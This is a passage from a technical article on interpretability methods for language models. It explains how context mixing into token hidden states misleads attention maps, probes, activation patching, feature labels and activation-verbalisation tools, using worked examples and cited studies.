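|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of weights | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Second set of weights | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 |

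The token "to" looks unimportant in one map and like almost the only source in the other. Brunner and colleagues proved that if a text has n tokens and a head's values have d numbers, a position's weights can change in at least n - d - 1 independent directions without changing the head's output. For a BERT head with 64-number values and a text of 128 tokens, that is at least 63 directions.

"On Identifiability in Transformers" proposed effective attention, a corrected measure that subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. In raw attention maps, BERT's middle layers seem to attend heavily to the token that separates text segments, but this peak disappears in effective attention maps. The two measures are identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverge as texts get longer.

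Effective attention still assigns the remaining weight to positions, so it doesn't undo the mixing of token information inside each vector. A claim that one word attends to another is safest in the first layer. In later layers, researchers should alter the attended token and its neighbours separately and see which alteration changes the attention weight.

### Probing for plural nouns at "these sheep"

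Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a causal decoder represents nouns as singular or plural. They train a linear probe on hidden states at the nouns in "this dog" and "these dogs", then test it on "this sheep" and "these sheep". The probe gets every answer right, so they conclude that the model represents "sheep" as plural in "these sheep". But the probe may only have learned to detect "these".

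A model with two coordinates shows how this could happen. The first coordinate records the number shown by the noun's own form, which is 1 for "dogs", -1 for "dog" and 0 for "sheep". The second records the preceding token, with 1 for "these", -1 for "this" and 0 for anything else. In the training phrases the two coordinates always agree, so the data give the probe no reason to prefer either. Ordinary training from zero weights them equally, and the probe's score is their sum:

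| Phrase | Noun's own form | Preceding token | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| this dog | -1 | -1 | -2 | singular |
| these dogs | 1 | 1 | 2 | plural |
| this sheep | 0 | -1 | -1 | singular |
| these sheep | 0 | 1 | 1 | plural |

The probe is right about "sheep" only because of the second coordinate.

**Swapping the neighbour.** Replacing "these" with "this" changes the score from 1 to -1. The own token has stayed the same, so the information must have come from the neighbour. This does not settle what kind of information it was, because the swap also changes how many sheep the phrase describes. The probe could be detecting a particular word or a general mark for plural. Swaps that keep the number but change or move the word can separate the two:

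| Phrase | If the probe detects "this" or "these" at offset -1 | If it detects number from any cue |
|---|---|---|
| this sheep | singular | singular |
| two sheep | no signal | plural |
| these old sheep | no signal | plural |
| the sheep | no signal | no signal |

As a baseline, the researcher can also train the same kind of probe on embeddings, before any attention is applied. On a balanced set of "this sheep" and "these sheep", a probe on the embedding of "sheep" gets 50% accuracy, which is chance, while a probe on the embedding of the preceding token gets 100%. The neighbour alone is enough for a perfect score, so the original test could not have shown that the hidden state at "sheep" contains anything beyond the neighbour's identity. The baseline does not establish whether the original probe relied on that identity.

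Klafka and Ettinger built this kind of control into their test sentences. They found that in GPT, probes identified the subject's animacy more accurately from the verb and the object than from the subject itself. A researcher who looked only at the subject's position would have underestimated what the model represented about the subject.

**Testing on unseen pairs.** Withholding the pair "these sheep" from training, as described earlier, rules out memorisation of the phrase, but a probe that detects "these" would still pass. The researcher can also withhold the neighbour, by training only on "this" and "these" and testing on "one", "two" and "several". A probe that detects "these" should fail this second test. A probe that passes when only the pair is new but fails when the neighbour is new has probably learned the neighbour's identity.

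### Removing the neighbour's identity

One could also delete the neighbour's identity from the hidden states and see whether the plural probe still works, though the result is easy to misread. A common way to do this is to find the directions that let a linear probe tell the preceding tokens apart, then remove those directions from every vector.

One reason is that this kind of removal also deletes everything that the neighbour's identity determines. It makes the average hidden state the same after every preceding token, so the average after plural words such as "these", "two" and "several" is the same as the average after "this" and "one". If the preceding word always determines whether the token is singular or plural, the accuracy of a linear probe for number will fall to chance, whether the model had copied the word itself or computed a general mark for plural.

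Removal can also delete information that came from the token itself. "Dogs" often follows "these", while "this dogs" is ungrammatical, so the plural marking of "dogs" helps to predict the preceding token. If the method learned only from "this dog" and "these dogs", it would find a single direction that combines both coordinates of the toy model, and removing that direction would erase both. Researchers could avoid this by choosing the directions using random pairings, including ungrammatical ones such as "these dog".

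The check is more informative when the immediate neighbour does not determine the answer. In "these old sheep", the token at offset -1 is "old". If a probe still detects the plural after the researcher removes that token's identity, its success does not depend on a linearly readable record of "old". But "these", two places back, could still be the source, and a non-linear trace of either word could remain. If the researcher puts the edited vectors back into the model, a later attention layer can copy "these" into the position of "sheep" again.

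### Replacing the state at one position

Suppose a researcher uses activation patching to move the vector at "sheep" from a run on "these sheep" into a run on "this sheep", and the model's next verb changes from "is" to "are". Both runs have the same word at that position, so the change must come from the effect of "these" on the vector, not from the word "sheep" itself.

Replacing a token's hidden state can also fail to remove all the information about that token, because other positions may already hold a copy. Solinsky and Pakhomov traced how Pythia-70m carries a subject's number to a later verb. Some of the information went directly from the noun to the end of the prompt, and in longer-distance cases some went through the token immediately after the noun, such as "that" in "The dogs that the woman sees". They found no relay through any other token. Replacing the noun's vector after the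 copy has reached "that" would leave this second route intact. A small effect at the noun would then show that the information had already been copied, not that the noun's number was unimportant.

A better experiment uses source texts that differ in one token at a time. To study the vector at "York" in "New York", the sources could be "Old York", which changes only the neighbour, and "New Jersey", which changes only "York" itself. Comparing their effects shows how much each token matters. Busigin and Pinter used pairs of this kind when they compared split words with the same first or last piece. Repeating the replacement at several layers and at the adjacent positions would also show whether the information has already been copied to another position.

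### Labelling features by token

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by looking at the tokens where it is most active. This method has the same weakness as a probe, because the feature may be responding to a neighbouring token.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature in the output of Pythia-70m's fifth attention layer that helps the model produce plural verbs. When the main subject of a sentence is plural, the model copies this feature onto all the tokens of the clause that follows. In "The boys that the mother", the feature can therefore appear at "mother", which is singular, because "boys", three words earlier, is plural.

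The misplaced feature also pushes the model towards a plural verb after "mother", even though the verb should agree with "mother", as in "The boys that the mother sees". When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed the feature at "mother", the model's preference for singular verbs increased. A researcher who labelled the feature "plural noun" from this position would be wrong about "mother", even though the feature does represent plural number and influences the verb.

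Labels are more reliable for features of the token embeddings, which neighbouring tokens cannot affect. One plural feature in Pythia's embedding table is strongest for words such as "balloons", "lamps" and "trucks", and another is strongest for words that refer to people, such as "teachers" and "farmers". For features in later layers, a simple check is to keep the token and change the words around it. If a feature's activity at "mother" falls when "boys" earlier in the text is changed to "boy", the feature's label should mention the earlier noun.

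Nearly all the number features that the same study found in the embeddings of Pythia, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b marked the plural, although its hypothetical example was a "singular" feature at "deer" in "one deer". The singular seems to be the default, which the models mostly leave unmarked. A missing singular feature at "deer" would therefore not show that "one" had no effect there.

### Describing hidden states in words

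Some newer tools use a second language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary language. One such tool, an activation oracle, answers questions about the vectors it receives, such as whether the source text is positive. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* explains that the oracle is partly trained to predict the text before or after a vector's position, so training rewards it for recovering neighbouring tokens.

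This makes correct answers hard to interpret. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, put the number of such training examples at about 600,000. Suppose a model is about to reconsider its reasoning just after the words "modular arithmetic", and the oracle reports that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic. Jakkli and colleagues point out that the oracle may simply have recovered the nearby words, a problem they call text inversion. A related paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion.

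#### Comparing descriptions with the text

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether common benchmarks require hidden states at all. The questions asked for facts about something in the input, such as the currency of a country. One method, Patchscopes, inserts a single vector into a model without further training. Another, LIT, trains a model to answer questions from the vectors at all positions. The researchers compared both with the same underlying model given only the input text and the question:

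| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes, one vector | 38% | 27% |
| LIT, all positions | 64% | 61% |
| Text only | 64% | 68% |

On average, neither method did better than answering from the input text. The researchers also trained a network to reconstruct the input from a single hidden state, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This gave the right currency 42% of the time, compared with 31% for Patchscopes, but the right constellation for a star only 8% of the time, compared with 28%. Text recovered from a single hidden state can therefore explain some of the successes, but not all.

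In a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. Both methods scored zero on all six attributes when the model that wrote the descriptions had not been trained on these people. When only the describing model had been trained on the facts, LIT gave the correct answer 12% to 45% of the time, although the model under study could not have supplied it. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. Still, a description can evidently reflect the describing model's own knowledge as well as the input.

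#### Evidence of more than the text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes a vector in words and another tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The descriptions sometimes quote the input, but they can't reproduce all of a long text because they are limited to under 500 tokens.

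The best answer so far to the text-inversion objection comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They took four open models and fine-tuned three copies of each to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. They gave the copies identical prompts that contained none of these words. A copy's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of positions, and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. The text was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the models.

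The descriptions reported a secret word that was not in the text, but the word was not a fact about the tokens whose descriptions mentioned it. If a description mentions "moon" at a punctuation mark, this shows that information about the moon is available there, but not that the model associates the moon with that punctuation mark.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give another example of a hidden state whose content has little to do with its own token. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, a likely rhyme for the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related changes in the description, converted the old and new versions into vectors, and added the difference to the hidden state at the line break only. The model then changed its rhyme in roughly half of the attempts,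 because the edit affected a plan it held at that position.

One position may not be enough to answer an open-ended question. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to reconsider its reasoning. The oracle's answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last vector and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The second score was higher than that of Qwen3-8B itself, which had the full text and the same question. This suggests the vectors added something useful, but a result based on 50 positions cannot be attributed to any one token.

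#### Which parts of a description to trust

An autoencoder's description of a hidden state is often most reliable about the state's own token. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an Alignment Forum post, reports that in experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, only 7.6% of the claims in the descriptions were true of the input text at the end of training. Yet the descriptions generally named the last token correctly, and this is the own token of the vector being described. An autoencoder first trained only on the paragraph about this token explained 67% of the variation in the vectors, compared with 70% for the full version. A good reconstruction can therefore depend mostly on the own token, so it is weak evidence for the description's other claims.

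Anthropic's larger autoencoder was more accurate, especially about general themes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of several nearby positions. Recurrence therefore helps to identify true claims about the context. However, neighbouring vectors can contain copies of the same token, so recurrence is not independent confirmation and does not show which token a claim concerns.

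The first check on any description of a hidden state is to ask a model the same question with only the text. A stronger check is to keep the text fixed and change the model, as Torrielli and colleagues did. To test whether a claim is about the hidden state's own token, researchers should instead keep the model fixed and change the neighbouring tokens. Bauer and colleagues tried to design training data that protects against text inversion. They had another model split a passage of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's words but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. Replacing an older set of questions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance.

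### When mixing is the object of study

A defender of local reading can reply that much of this mixing is what researchers want to study, because a word's meaning depends on its context. In "We were sitting on the river bank", a model has to use "river" to settle what "bank" means. A vector at "bank" with no trace of "river" would be easier to assign to one token but a worse representation of the word in this sentence. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know whether the model represents these sheep as plural should not treat the information from "these" as contamination.

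This reply is right about many claims about what the information describes, and it changes what the researcher has to show. A representation of the sheep as plural should appear after "two" and "several" as well as after "these", and changing it should affect a later verb. A record that the preceding token was "these" need not pass either test. If both tests are passed, the researcher can say that the hidden state at "sheep" represents the sheep as plural and that this information came from "these".

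Even that claim needs qualifying in a causal decoder. The vector at "sheep" is identical in "these sheep graze" and "these sheep farmers complain", because it depends only on "sheep" and the words before it. In the second sentence, "these" modifies "farmers", and "sheep" does not refer to several particular animals. If the vector encodes "sheep" as plural, it can only reflect the most likely reading of the phrase so far.

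The appeal to meaning in context also doesn't account for all the information that leaks from neighbouring tokens. The plural feature at "mother" comes from "boys" and describes the boys. Even in context, it is not a fact about the mother, so a correct label has to name a word other than the one at that position.
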